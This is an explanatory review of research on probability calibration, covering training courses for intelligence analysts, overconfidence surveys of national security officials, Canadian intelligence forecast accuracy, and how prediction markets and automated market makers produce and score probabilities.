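Unlike the art students, the analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study were underconfident on one kind of question before training. This gave the researchers an unplanned chance to see whether training would raise confidence where it was too low.

The 70 analysts worked across the Canadian government and averaged five years' experience in intelligence. About a week before the course and again a couple of days after, they judged 20 true/false statements about which of two cities was larger and gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities. The researchers had used results from an earlier group to match the two sets of questions for difficulty or familiarity.

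On the range questions, calibration improved substantially (d = 1.05, meaning the average improvement was slightly bigger than the standard deviation of the analysts' individual changes). The analysts were still overconfident after the course, but much less so. The published averages imply that their 90% ranges contained the true population less than half the time before the course and between about 64% and 76% of the time afterwards.

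On the true/false statements, the analysts became more underconfident (d = 0.37). They got 80% right before the course and 76% after it, a drop that could be due to chance. That drop alone would have made them look less underconfident, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four points on questions where it was already too low.

Averaging the two formats would have hidden this. Combined overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but the final figure was that low only because overconfidence on the ranges cancelled out underconfidence on the statements.

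Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts more cautious in general. Better self-knowledge should have raised their confidence on the statements and lowered it on the ranges, but it fell on both. The course content also encourages lower confidence. Its examples deal mainly with overconfidence, and trainees are told several times that they are probably overconfident. For range questions, they are advised to start with extremely wide ranges. In the premortem, they look only for reasons to doubt an answer.

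They also cite the lack of any link between analysts' gains on the two formats, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Each test had only 20 questions of each type, so an analyst's score can easily move ten points by luck, which could hide a real link.

The study had no control group, so taking a second test or thinking about cities for two weeks could have caused some of the changes. It seems unlikely that either would make people less confident on both formats, but a group that took the tests without the course would have shown whether they did. The second test also came too soon to show whether the effects lasted.

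The result matters because the analysts' usual judgements are more like true/false answers than numerical ranges. Earlier research also found underconfidence in more than 2,000 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. A course that lowers confidence in every kind of judgement might therefore improve the numerical ranges that analysts rarely produce but worsen the judgements they make every day.

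#### Does the premortem do more?

Thinking of reasons against an answer is more likely than most of the course to improve judgement itself. Koriat and colleagues asked 200 volunteers to answer general knowledge questions and then write one reason for their answer, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer made no difference, presumably because people think of such reasons unprompted. Writing a reason against it improved calibration. The volunteers became slightly less confident but also got slightly more answers right, which lower confidence alone could not explain. Writing one of each helped too little to rule out chance.

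Repeatedly telling people to think about why they might be wrong could act as a strong hint to lower their stated confidence. Perceptronics' report describes an experiment in which some people saw a question with one possible answer and others saw the same question with a second possible answer added. Those who saw the second answer were less overconfident, although nobody had told them to doubt themselves. This supports the idea that considering alternatives accounts for part of the improvement. But another group in the same experiment, who had to give reasons for and against their answers, did no better than usual.

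### From quiz questions to real forecasts

People who practise calibration on questions such as city populations want to improve their judgement on other subjects, so the benefit has to carry over. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training experiments, it carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether calibration training in one domain improves calibration in another, using 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students. The students gave 80% confidence ranges for general knowledge questions, and about half then received feedback and advice. In that group, the share of ranges containing the truth rose from 42% to 59% on new general knowledge questions. On petroleum questions it was only 50%, almost the same as for students who had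 received no feedback.

This apparent lack of transfer may hide some benefit, because the groups were poorly matched. Before the study, 72% of the comparison group had already learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. The trained students did better on the petroleum questions than on their own first quiz, but at best about half of the gain carried over, even though the question format was identical.

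*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which 153 business students each made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. Under 30 minutes of general training on the more challenging version of an app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The researchers compared students who were similar on recorded characteristics, so unrecorded differences could have affected the result. They describe it as only a proof of concept.

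*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people, in which neither of two kinds of feedback improved calibration. Participants picked the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group got no feedback. A second group learned after each question whether they were right, and saw their percentage correct after each block of questions. A third group got all of this plus a score for each answer and a summary of how over- or underconfident they had been.

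The scores came from the Practical scoring rule, which Greenberg designed for the training app. Open Philanthropy released the app free of charge in 2018 and, according to Muehlhauser (2018), in *New web app for calibration training*, stopped maintaining it in 2024. The rule adapts the logarithmic score to match what the app's users expected, so right answers earn points and wrong ones lose them, with more at stake the more confident the learner is. An answer at 50% scores zero, and there is a limit to how much anyone can win or lose on a single question. A formula with these features, for a maximum of 10 points and a cap of 99% on confidence, is:

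Points = 10 × ln(2p) / ln(1.98)

Here p is the probability that the learner gave to the correct answer.

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 4.9 | −7.5 |
| 90% | 8.6 | −23.6 |
| 99% | 10 | −57.3 |

Someone who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time loses about one point per question on average. If they said 70% instead, they would gain a little over one. Over many questions, the learner therefore has a clear incentive to become better calibrated, but on any one question they are still rewarded for being confident and right.

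Martin and Mandel's null result deserves more weight than the football result. Their samples were several times larger, and they looked for improvement on the task people were practising, where it should be easiest to find. Their experiments don't rule out all calibration training, though. The students in Stone and Opel's study got individual advice as well as numbers, and had to repeat the advice back before they continued. Sieck and Arkes had people predict the opinions of prospective jurors. Ordinary calibration feedback failed in two of their experiments too, but an enhanced version reduced overconfidence in a third.

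A computer may also be able to give the advice. Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, gave people computer-generated feedback on their own forecasts and compared them with an untrained group. People predicted baseball games in one experiment and, in the other, whether players would go bust in a version of blackjack. Training again lowered confidence in both experiments, but it clearly improved calibration only in the blackjack one.

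Lower confidence can also make people more willing to use outside help. The people in Sieck and Arkes's experiments could consult a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly, but they rarely did, and they were less accurate than the equation. When the enhanced feedback lowered their confidence, they used the equation more and their judgements improved. A course that teaches only caution may therefore still lead an overconfident expert to look up a base rate or ask a colleague.

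### An experiment to tell them apart

Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty of the questions in both the training and the test. A full version would randomly assign people to practise on hard questions, easy questions or a mixture. Those given hard questions would mostly learn that they were overconfident, and those given easy ones that they were underconfident. A fourth group would get only a short warning about overconfidence, like the two-minute one that researchers have tried on national security officials, and a fifth would do something unrelated. Everyone would then answer the same new mixture of hard and easy questions, in both true/false and range formats.

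If practice only moves confidence up or down, people who trained on hard questions will become less confident about everything, and people who trained on easy questions will become more confident about everything. If it improves self-knowledge, confidence will fall on the hard questions and rise on the easy ones, whichever kind people practised on. The results for true/false questions might look like this:

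| | Confidence on hard questions (60% right) | Confidence on easy questions (85% right) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Afterwards, if hard practice only lowers confidence | 65% | 70% | 0.20 |
| Afterwards, if practice improves self-knowledge | 62% | 83% | 0.84 |

*Invented figures.*

The group that was only warned about overconfidence would show how much of any change comes from the warning. The researchers would need to classify the questions in advance, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did, and ask each person far more than 20 of each type, so that luck doesn't hide individual differences. Some months later, the same people would forecast events in their own field, including some they found easy to predict. If the course had taught them only caution, they would do worst on the easy ones.

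## Are policy officials badly calibrated, and does brief training help them?

Most experiments on calibration have used students and volunteers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials, whose job includes judging the world correctly, and found them so overconfident that most would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. By contrast, researchers who scored Canadian intelligence analysts' real forecasts found them accurate and well calibrated, though slightly too cautious.

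### The surveys

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 19 classes at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. The participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from bodies such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. More than 90% of most classes took part, so the results don't depend on a few volunteers.

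Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The surveys produced 63,130 judgements on more than 250 questions.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Officials could therefore tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but an 80-point difference in their confidence corresponded to only a 25-point difference in how often the statements were true. Even when they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

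The officials' average Brier score was 0.280 on the 0 to 1 scale, where always answering 50% scores 0.250. About two thirds of them did worse than 0.250, and 16% did worse than they could have expected to by picking probabilities at random. They knew something about the subjects, but overconfidence worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them. The statements they rated at 90%, for example, scored 0.35 on average. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

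Online workers who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident as the officials. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were much better calibrated. Events they called 80% likely happened 75% of the time, while statements the officials called 80% likely were true 55% of the time. But those forecasters chose their questions, had time to look things up and saw their scores. The officials had to answer hard questions from memory, so the surveys probably exaggerate how overconfident they are about matters they know well.

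### Two minutes of reading

Friedman also ran a randomised test of very short training. Before answering the questions, 689 officials read that earlier classes had been overconfident, saw a graph of those classes' results and learned that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. This took them two minutes on average. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

| Group | Average distance of answers from 50% | Brier score (0 to 1) |
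|---|---|---|
| No training | 28 points | 0.291 |
| Two minutes of training | 23 points | 0.274 |
| Answering 50% throughout | 0 points | 0.250 |

The trained group scored 6% better, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In Friedman's mediation analysis, greater caution accounted for 91% of the gain, though the margin of error runs from 65% to 148%. There is little sign that the officials became better at telling true statements from false ones, and the training text didn't teach them how.

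Even after training, the officials scored worse than someone who answered 50% every time, although those answers would have been useless. The officials needed to become much less certain while still giving higher probabilities to the likelier statements, and they only partly managed this.

Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasted even a day. Friedman notes that the text may have worked as a reminder and taught no lasting skill, and suggests that organisations could build such reminders into their standard procedures, so that staff would see them each time they made a judgement. The colleges have already added the training to their core courses, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*.

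### The wording of the question

The officials were more overconfident about statements they thought true than about those they thought false. When they judged a statement 90% likely to be true, they were off by 33 percentage points, and when they judged it 10% likely, by 22. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, meaning a tendency to believe false statements. The pattern might have been an accident of the survey, for example if it included many plausible falsehoods, so Friedman tested the bias directly.

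Some officials, chosen at random, estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010. Others estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions like this, they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the questions. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with the statements they are given.

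A ten-point difference in a forecast is enough to change the answer to a policy question. Suppose a ministry's staff have no idea whether Chinese AI models will overtake American ones next year. Asked for the chance that the Chinese models will overtake, they might say 55%. Asked for the chance that the American models will stay ahead, they might also say 55%, which puts the chance of overtaking at 45%. A minister who saw only one of these answers would get a different impression depending on which question the staff had been asked.

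One remedy is to put each version of the question to half of the staff, subtract the second group's answer from 100%, and average the result with the first group's answer. In this example, that gives 50%. Friedman recommends having people divide 100% among all the possible explanations or outcomes instead of judging one alone. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Estimating the chances of both uses together might have made the rocket explanation harder to overlook.

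### Facts and forecasts

Only about 4% of the judgements were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials were even more overconfident about these than about facts, and more biased towards false positives, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to factual quizzes. This doesn't prove that people judge the future worse than the present, because the forecasts may have been harder. Many officials also answered the same forecasting question, so one surprising event could make a whole class look overconfident.

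### Words and numbers

Officials usually express uncertainty in words, so Friedman had some of them choose from seven terms, ranging from "remote" to "almost certainly". They were still overconfident. Statements they called almost certain were true only 68% of the time. Friedman concludes that using words instead of numbers made no meaningful difference to the results.

That is true of the general finding of overconfidence, but an earlier experiment found that officials were less accurate when they answered in numbers than in words. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser randomly assigned 208 officials to answer in numbers or in the same seven terms (*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, 2017). To compare the groups fairly, the researchers sorted the numbers into seven bands matching the terms and gave every answer in a band the same value. The officials who used numbers scored 14%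 worse because their answers were more extreme, on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words. Other ways of translating the words into numbers reduced the gap to as little as 6% but did not remove it.

Friedman and colleagues found that the weakest performers accounted for most of the gap. It shrank to 5% when the worst-scoring quarter of officials was excluded, and was too small to distinguish from chance among those who scored better than the median. The researchers think this suggests that training or more effort could remove most of the problem. However, if using numbers worsens people's scores, the worst quarter will contain more of the people who used numbers, and excluding it will shrink the gap even if numbers affect everyone equally.

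When a forecast expresses probability in words, readers may not take "likely" to mean what the writer intended. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of Canadian intelligence forecasts and found that they were substantially less accurate when readers relied on their own interpretation of the words. Mandel and Irwin recommend using numbers instead. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, reports that analysts have resisted this, partly because they find it hard to calculate a number for such uncertain events.

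Two experiments found no sign that numbers make officials reckless, though another common worry is that they make guesses look scientific and so encourage rash decisions. In one, Friedman and colleagues described a planned hostage rescue to 199 officials at another military college, giving the risks in words to some and in numbers to others. On a seven-point scale, average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. In the other, the group of 208 read about three kinds of operation, and numbers made no clear difference to their overall support.

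### The Canadian forecasts

All of this evidence comes from surveys. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) instead scored 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports, written between 2005 and 2011 by fifteen analysts in the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Barnes ran their division, which covered the Middle East and Africa, and had given analysts a fixed list of terms with a probability for each, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain", as Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options. The numbers stayed in the internal drafts, where analysts used them as a reminder of what the words meant, and the researchers later used them to score the forecasts.

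The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074 on the 0 to 1 scale. That is 0.240 for the uncertainty of the questions, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus only 0.016 for calibration error. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of the forecasts. Their main fault was underconfidence, as their probabilities were on average about eight percentage points too close to 50%.

Easy questions might explain some of this success. One forecast, for instance, was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes's larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), looked into this. It scored 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. Forecasts that reports highlighted as key judgements were as good as the rest. The most confident forecasts, which should have been the easiest, separated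 events from non-events less well than the others.

These results count against the idea that the analysts did well only because their questions were easy. But the analysts could choose what to forecast and how precisely to word it, and another 1,609 forecasts in the second study were too vague to score. Even if all of those had been counted as 50%, the analysts would still have been much more accurate than guessing. The officials in Friedman's surveys, by contrast, had to put a number on every statement, including those outside their field.

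### Why the two groups differ

The Canadian analysts also had time and help. They specialised in their regions and usually consulted other experts, and a manager reviewed each forecast. Mandel and Barnes therefore describe the forecasts as the work of an organisation more than of individuals. Friedman's surveys measured what officials think before any consultation or review.

Accountability is another possible reason. An analyst who gets an important forecast wrong has to answer to managers and senior readers, while an official who gets a survey question wrong faces no consequences. The Canadian analysts' errors fit this explanation. Unlike most people, they were more underconfident on harder questions, by a median of 10.6 points compared with 4.4 on easier ones. They were also more cautious when a forecast mattered more to policymakers. Friedman similarly suggests that the analysts' organisation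 may have overcorrected their natural overconfidence.

Professional review does not always have this effect. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in formal US intelligence estimates. The judgements were very overconfident at first but improved over time. Another study compared 99 US intelligence forecasts with the intelligence community's prediction market and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Accountability isn't essential for good calibration, since Moore and colleagues found little overconfidence among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, whose careers were not at stake.

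No study has tested the same officials both in quick surveys and in reviewed work, so the evidence can't separate the effects of time, review, accountability and choice of questions. It does show that a correction that helps one group can harm another. Mandel and Barnes cut the typical calibration error of the Canadian forecasts from 12.7 points to 4.6 by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. However, they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to design it, and they advise other organisations not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

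That adjustment would have moved statements Friedman's officials rated at 90% to 100%, worsening the average score on those statements from 0.35 to 0.43. Conversely, if the two-minute warning lowered the Canadian analysts' confidence by five points, as it did the officials', their underconfidence would grow from about eight points to thirteen.

A training programme should therefore measure its trainees' bias before trying to correct it, using the kind of judgement they make at work. Friedman's survey takes about twenty minutes per class, including feedback, but it measures only quick intuition. To assess finished reports, an organisation has to record the probability assigned to each forecast and later check what happened, as Barnes's division did. Staff may be overconfident in the survey but underconfident in their reports. In that case, a warning about overconfidence should apply to meetings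 where they have to answer on the spot, and their reports should give probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

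## How do prediction markets produce probabilities, and how accurate are they?

A prediction market lets traders profit by correcting prices that other people's biases have distorted, whereas courses and warnings try to improve the probabilities that each person gives. In experiments, market prices have been more accurate than a plain average of people's forecasts, and about as accurate as an average that gives more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters. Large public markets have also been fairly accurate, though their prices are wrong in some predictable ways.

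### From a price to a probability

In May 2025, people could bet on US inflation at Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. One contract paid $1 if consumer prices rose by more than 0.3% in April, and nothing otherwise. Six days before the announcement, "yes" cost 32 cents and "no" cost 72 cents (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026, *Makers and Takers*).

For a trader who thought the chance was 40%, a "yes" contract was worth 40 cents on average, so buying it at 32 cents brought an expected gain of 8 cents, less a fee of about 1.5 cents. Such traders buy up the cheapest offers, which pushes the price up. A trader who thought the chance was 20% could expect the same gain from buying "no", which pushes the price of "yes" down.

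Kalshi's website showed a 28% chance because the last "yes" contract had sold for 28 cents. But anyone who wanted to buy "yes" immediately had to pay 32 cents, so the prices implied a range of 28% to 32%. In markets with few traders, the range can be much wider.

Even a single clear price may not equal the traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Charles Manski in which all traders have the same amount of money and bet all of it on whichever side they think is too cheap. Each pair of contracts pays out $1 in total, so at a price of 60 cents, "yes" buyers put up 60% of the money and "no" buyers put up 40%. This means 60% of traders think the chance is above 60%, but the price doesn't show how far above. If they think it is just above 60% and everyone else thinks it is 0%, the average belief is 36%. If they are certain of "yes" and everyone else thinks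 the chance is just below 60%, the average is 84%.

Real traders rarely stake everything. Later work showed that the price equals traders' average belief if their beliefs are spread symmetrically and they size their bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. This result does not hold under other standard assumptions about how people treat risk.

The average belief can also be wrong, and markets may do well because they don't depend on it. Under the "marginal trader" hypothesis, a few well-informed people set the price by betting against everyone else's mistakes. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found support for this in data from Kalshi on its 2024 election markets. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the money, and their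 choice of side was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

A study of Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, reached a similar conclusion. One of the study's researchers writes in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that, across 1.7 million accounts, an informed minority rather than the crowd made prices accurate. Large winnings did not reliably identify that minority. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners did better than a benchmark built from random outcomes.

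### An automated market maker

A trader needs someone to trade with, and in a market of fifty colleagues there may be nobody offering a price on most questions. The economist Robin Hanson's solution, the logarithmic market scoring rule, is a computer program that always offers to trade. It keeps count of the "yes" and "no" shares it has sold and applies two formulas:

Cost = b × ln(e^(yes/b) + e^(no/b))

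Price of "yes" = e^(yes/b) / (e^(yes/b) + e^(no/b))

Here "yes" and "no" are the numbers of yes and no shares sold. A buyer pays the difference between the cost after the purchase and the cost before it. The organiser chooses b, and with a larger b each purchase moves the price less.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. The price of "yes" is 50%, and the cost formula gives 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. Someone then buys 40.5 "yes" shares, each of which pays $1 if the event happens. The formula now gives 91.6, so the buyer pays the difference, about $22.30. That averages 55 cents per share because the price rises from 50% to 60% during the purchase.

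If the true chance is 60%, the shares are worth $24.3 on average and the buyer's expected profit is $2.0. If it is 70%, the expected profit is $6.1, but a buyer who believed the chance was 70% could expect a larger profit by continuing to buy.

| Price after buying | Shares | Cost | Expected profit if the true chance is 60% | Expected profit if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5 | $22.3 | $2.0 | $6.1 |
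| 70% | 84.7 | $51.1 | −$0.2 | $8.2 |
| 80% | 138.6 | $91.6 | −$8.5 | $5.4 |

The program in effect pays each trader for improving on the previous trader's logarithmic score, so traders expect to earn most by moving the price to the probability they believe. The buyer who moves the price from 50% to 60% gains $18.2 (100 × ln(60/50)) if the event happens and loses $22.3 (100 × ln(40/50)) if it doesn't.

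The organiser covers the program's losses. With b at 100 and an opening price of 50%, these can't exceed about $69.30 on a yes/no question, however many people trade. The work of running the market is an additional cost.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether the program improves accuracy. In year 3 of the IARPA tournament, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one of two play-money markets. People in one market traded with the program, while people in the other traded only with each other. Across 147 questions, prices scored 0.211 on the 0 to 2 scale in the market with the program and 0.245 in the market without it.

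Most of the advantage seems to have come from questions with fewer than 100 traders and from the early part of the period each question was open. Hanson's theory predicts this, but the advantage was only weakly linked to the number of traders, and traders chose their own questions.

### Markets against polls of the same crowd

The Good Judgment Project also compared markets with polls, in which people state probabilities and receive scores. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports that the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls to forecast 261 events. Prices in the markets, which had no automated program, were more accurate than a plain average of the polled forecasts. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then adjusted the result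 for excessive caution. The polls' lead was largest in the early stages of long-running questions. The comparison left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so they can't explain the polls' lead.

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared market prices with the same traders' stated beliefs on 113 questions. Each time one of the 535 traders placed an order, they first had to state how likely they thought the event was.

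| Method | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Using only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Also weighting people by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also moving the result away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market prices | 0.227 |
| Average of market prices and the adjusted beliefs | 0.210 |

The last adjustment to the beliefs turned an average of 70%, for example, into 84%. Averages tend to be too close to 50% because each person knows only part of the evidence, and when several people independently lean the same way, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one person's. The researchers had set the size of each adjustment using data from an earlier year rather than from these questions.

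The adjusted beliefs scored 0.210, about 7% better than the prices (the paper's text gives 12%, which doesn't match its scores), but this difference could be due to chance. Averaging the beliefs with the prices gave the same score, and this improvement was statistically significant because it was more consistent, appearing on 85% of the questions. The traders evidently knew things that the price did not fully reflect. However, they could see the current price when they stated their beliefs, so a poll held without a market might have done worse.

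In the tournament's final year, Atanasov and colleagues compared team polls with markets that used the automated program, and neither was clearly better. On a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the markets scored 0.215 and the polls 0.203 among ordinary forecasters, and 0.173 and 0.156 among superforecasters. Choosing better forecasters made much more difference than choosing between the systems, since superforecasters beat a crowd three times as large by about 21%. The comparison between systems is less reliable for superforecasters because the project did not assign them to the two systems at random.

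Polls were better than markets at showing which ordinary forecasters had skill. People's rankings from one year to the next correlated at 0.38 in polls but only 0.20 in markets, where a single large bet can decide a trader's earnings.

In *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023) used their model of bias, information and noise to examine how different ways of combining forecasts improve accuracy. Plain averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Markets also reduced bias and captured more of the information people held. This makes sense because a market lets the best-informed person keep betting until the price moves, while an average counts that person's forecast only once.

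An organisation that has scored its staff's forecasts for a year or two can therefore expect a weighted poll to be about as accurate as a market, and a poll is easier to run. A market is more useful to a new group with no past scores, because members decide how much to stake on each question.

### The US intelligence community's market

US intelligence agencies have run a prediction market on a classified network, open only to their own analysts. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared its forecasts with those in ordinary intelligence reports. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 reports on the market as questions. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so experienced analysts who did not use the market read each report and estimated the probability it implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage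 points closer to the truth.

In his reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, Mandel (2019) argued that the study had not really measured the accuracy of the reports. Each of the five readers had given a personal forecast on the same question before opening a report, and another at the end. Mandel scored these forecasts too.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
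| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' first estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast, after reading the report | 0.150 |

*Lower is better. Mandel does not state whether the scale runs to 1 or 2.*

Before reading the reports, the readers made individual forecasts that were as accurate as the market's. They did worse only when they had to work out what someone else's report meant, and even then their estimates tended to follow their own opinions (a correlation of 0.52). The reports' poor score may therefore reflect the difficulty of turning a whole report into one number. But policymakers face much the same difficulty, so they would lose some of that accuracy too, even if the report's writers had a better forecast in mind.

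Mandel also points out that the two groups of forecasters were not comparable. Analysts chose whether to join the market, which questions to bet on and when, while the writers of the reports usually had their topics and deadlines set for them. Analysts in the market also found out how accurate they had been, and people who volunteer to make numerical forecasts may be better at it. Mandel suggests giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, who would state their own probabilities.

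*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes part of the superforecasters' well-known lead over the intelligence community to the Good Judgment Project's better method of combining forecasts. Penn Today reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts beat the intelligence community's by about 30%, but the paper calls it a misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by this much.

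### Betting on whether experiments replicate

Researchers have also used markets to predict whether a published finding will hold up when someone repeats the study. These markets are small and cover technical subjects, so they resemble a market inside a research organisation more than election markets do.

In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on 28 experiments from classic psychology articles, which a team based at the University of Hong Kong was repeating. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Participants first gave a probability for each study in a survey, then had two weeks to trade with $50 from the researchers. There were two rounds, with 64 and 50 traders.

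| | Market | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (57% actually replicated) | 70% | 65% |
| Correlation with outcomes | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 95% confidence interval for the correlation | 0.07 to 0.69 | −0.12 to 0.58 |

Both the survey and the market were too optimistic, the market slightly more so. The market's prices were better at separating the studies that replicated from those that didn't, but with only 28 studies the two confidence intervals overlap heavily. The researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance and advise caution. Earlier replication projects, taken together, found almost no difference, with correlations of 0.58 for markets and 0.56 for surveys. The market also had an advantage because people traded after thinking about each study for the survey. On this evidence, a survey captures most of what researchers can predict about replications, and neither method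 is accurate enough to replace the replications themselves.

### The record of public markets

The 2024 US presidential election is the public markets' most famous success. Crane and Strumpf scored daily forecasts over the campaign's final month on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better. Kalshi, Polymarket, the Betfair betting exchange and a group of British bookmakers scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, a smaller market that limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Three polling models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

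The gap is limited evidence that the markets forecast better, because all of these scores depend on one event. The models gave Donald Trump a chance of 50% to 51% on average, and the four larger markets gave 57% to 60%. A constant forecast of 59% would have scored 0.17 when Trump won but 0.35 if he had lost, while a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way. Kalshi also beat the models across 56 state and district contests (0.041 against 0.046 and 0.053), but states tend to swing together, so these were far from 56 independent tests.

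Measuring calibration requires many more events. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le estimated how far prices should move towards or away from 50% to match how often the events happened. The table applies these estimates to a Kalshi contract trading at 70 cents.

| Subject | Last hour | Two days to a week before closing | More than a month before |
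|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |

*Actual chance implied by a price of 70 cents, calculated from Le's slopes alone. Le's full correction also allows for "yes" winning too often or too rarely overall.*

Prices for sport and cryptocurrency were close to the right probabilities even well before markets closed. Political prices were too close to 50% on both Kalshi and Polymarket. More than a month before closing, prices on every subject in the table were too close to 50%, which matters for questions about AI that won't be resolved for a long time.

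The political markets were informative despite their poor calibration. They had the best discrimination of the six subjects Le studied, and calibration error accounted for 0.024 of their average Brier score of 0.119 (on a scale of 0 to 1).

Thousands of these millions of trades can concern the same election, so they are not all independent evidence. When Le allowed for this, the margins of error grew about fiftyfold. Bürgi and colleagues, who covered Kalshi only up to April 2025, found a weaker bias in politics than in most other subjects. They looked at the last ten days before closing and counted every contract equally, while Le's main estimates include earlier prices and give heavily traded contracts more weight. Correcting a political price mechanically from either study would be unwise.

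Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues found that forecasts of company earnings derived from prediction market prices were more accurate than those of professional analysts, though the prices overreacted in the short term. City AM reports that the markets were right 78% of the time one day before the announcement, compared with 62% for analysts.

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) tried to compare real-money markets with the forecasting site Metaculus and with Manifold, where users write their own questions and bet play money. Too few questions appeared on both kinds of site for a comparison. The article, whose author runs an AI forecasting company, concludes that the real-money exchanges have not been shown to be more accurate than earlier methods.

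#### Overpriced longshots

Gamblers have long paid too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found the same bias in 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts on Kalshi. On average, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

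Large percentage losses on low-priced contracts often reflect only small errors in probability. If a contract that costs 5 cents and pays $1 wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average before fees, although the price is only two percentage points too high. But the difference between 5% and 3% could matter a great deal to someone monitoring a rare disaster.

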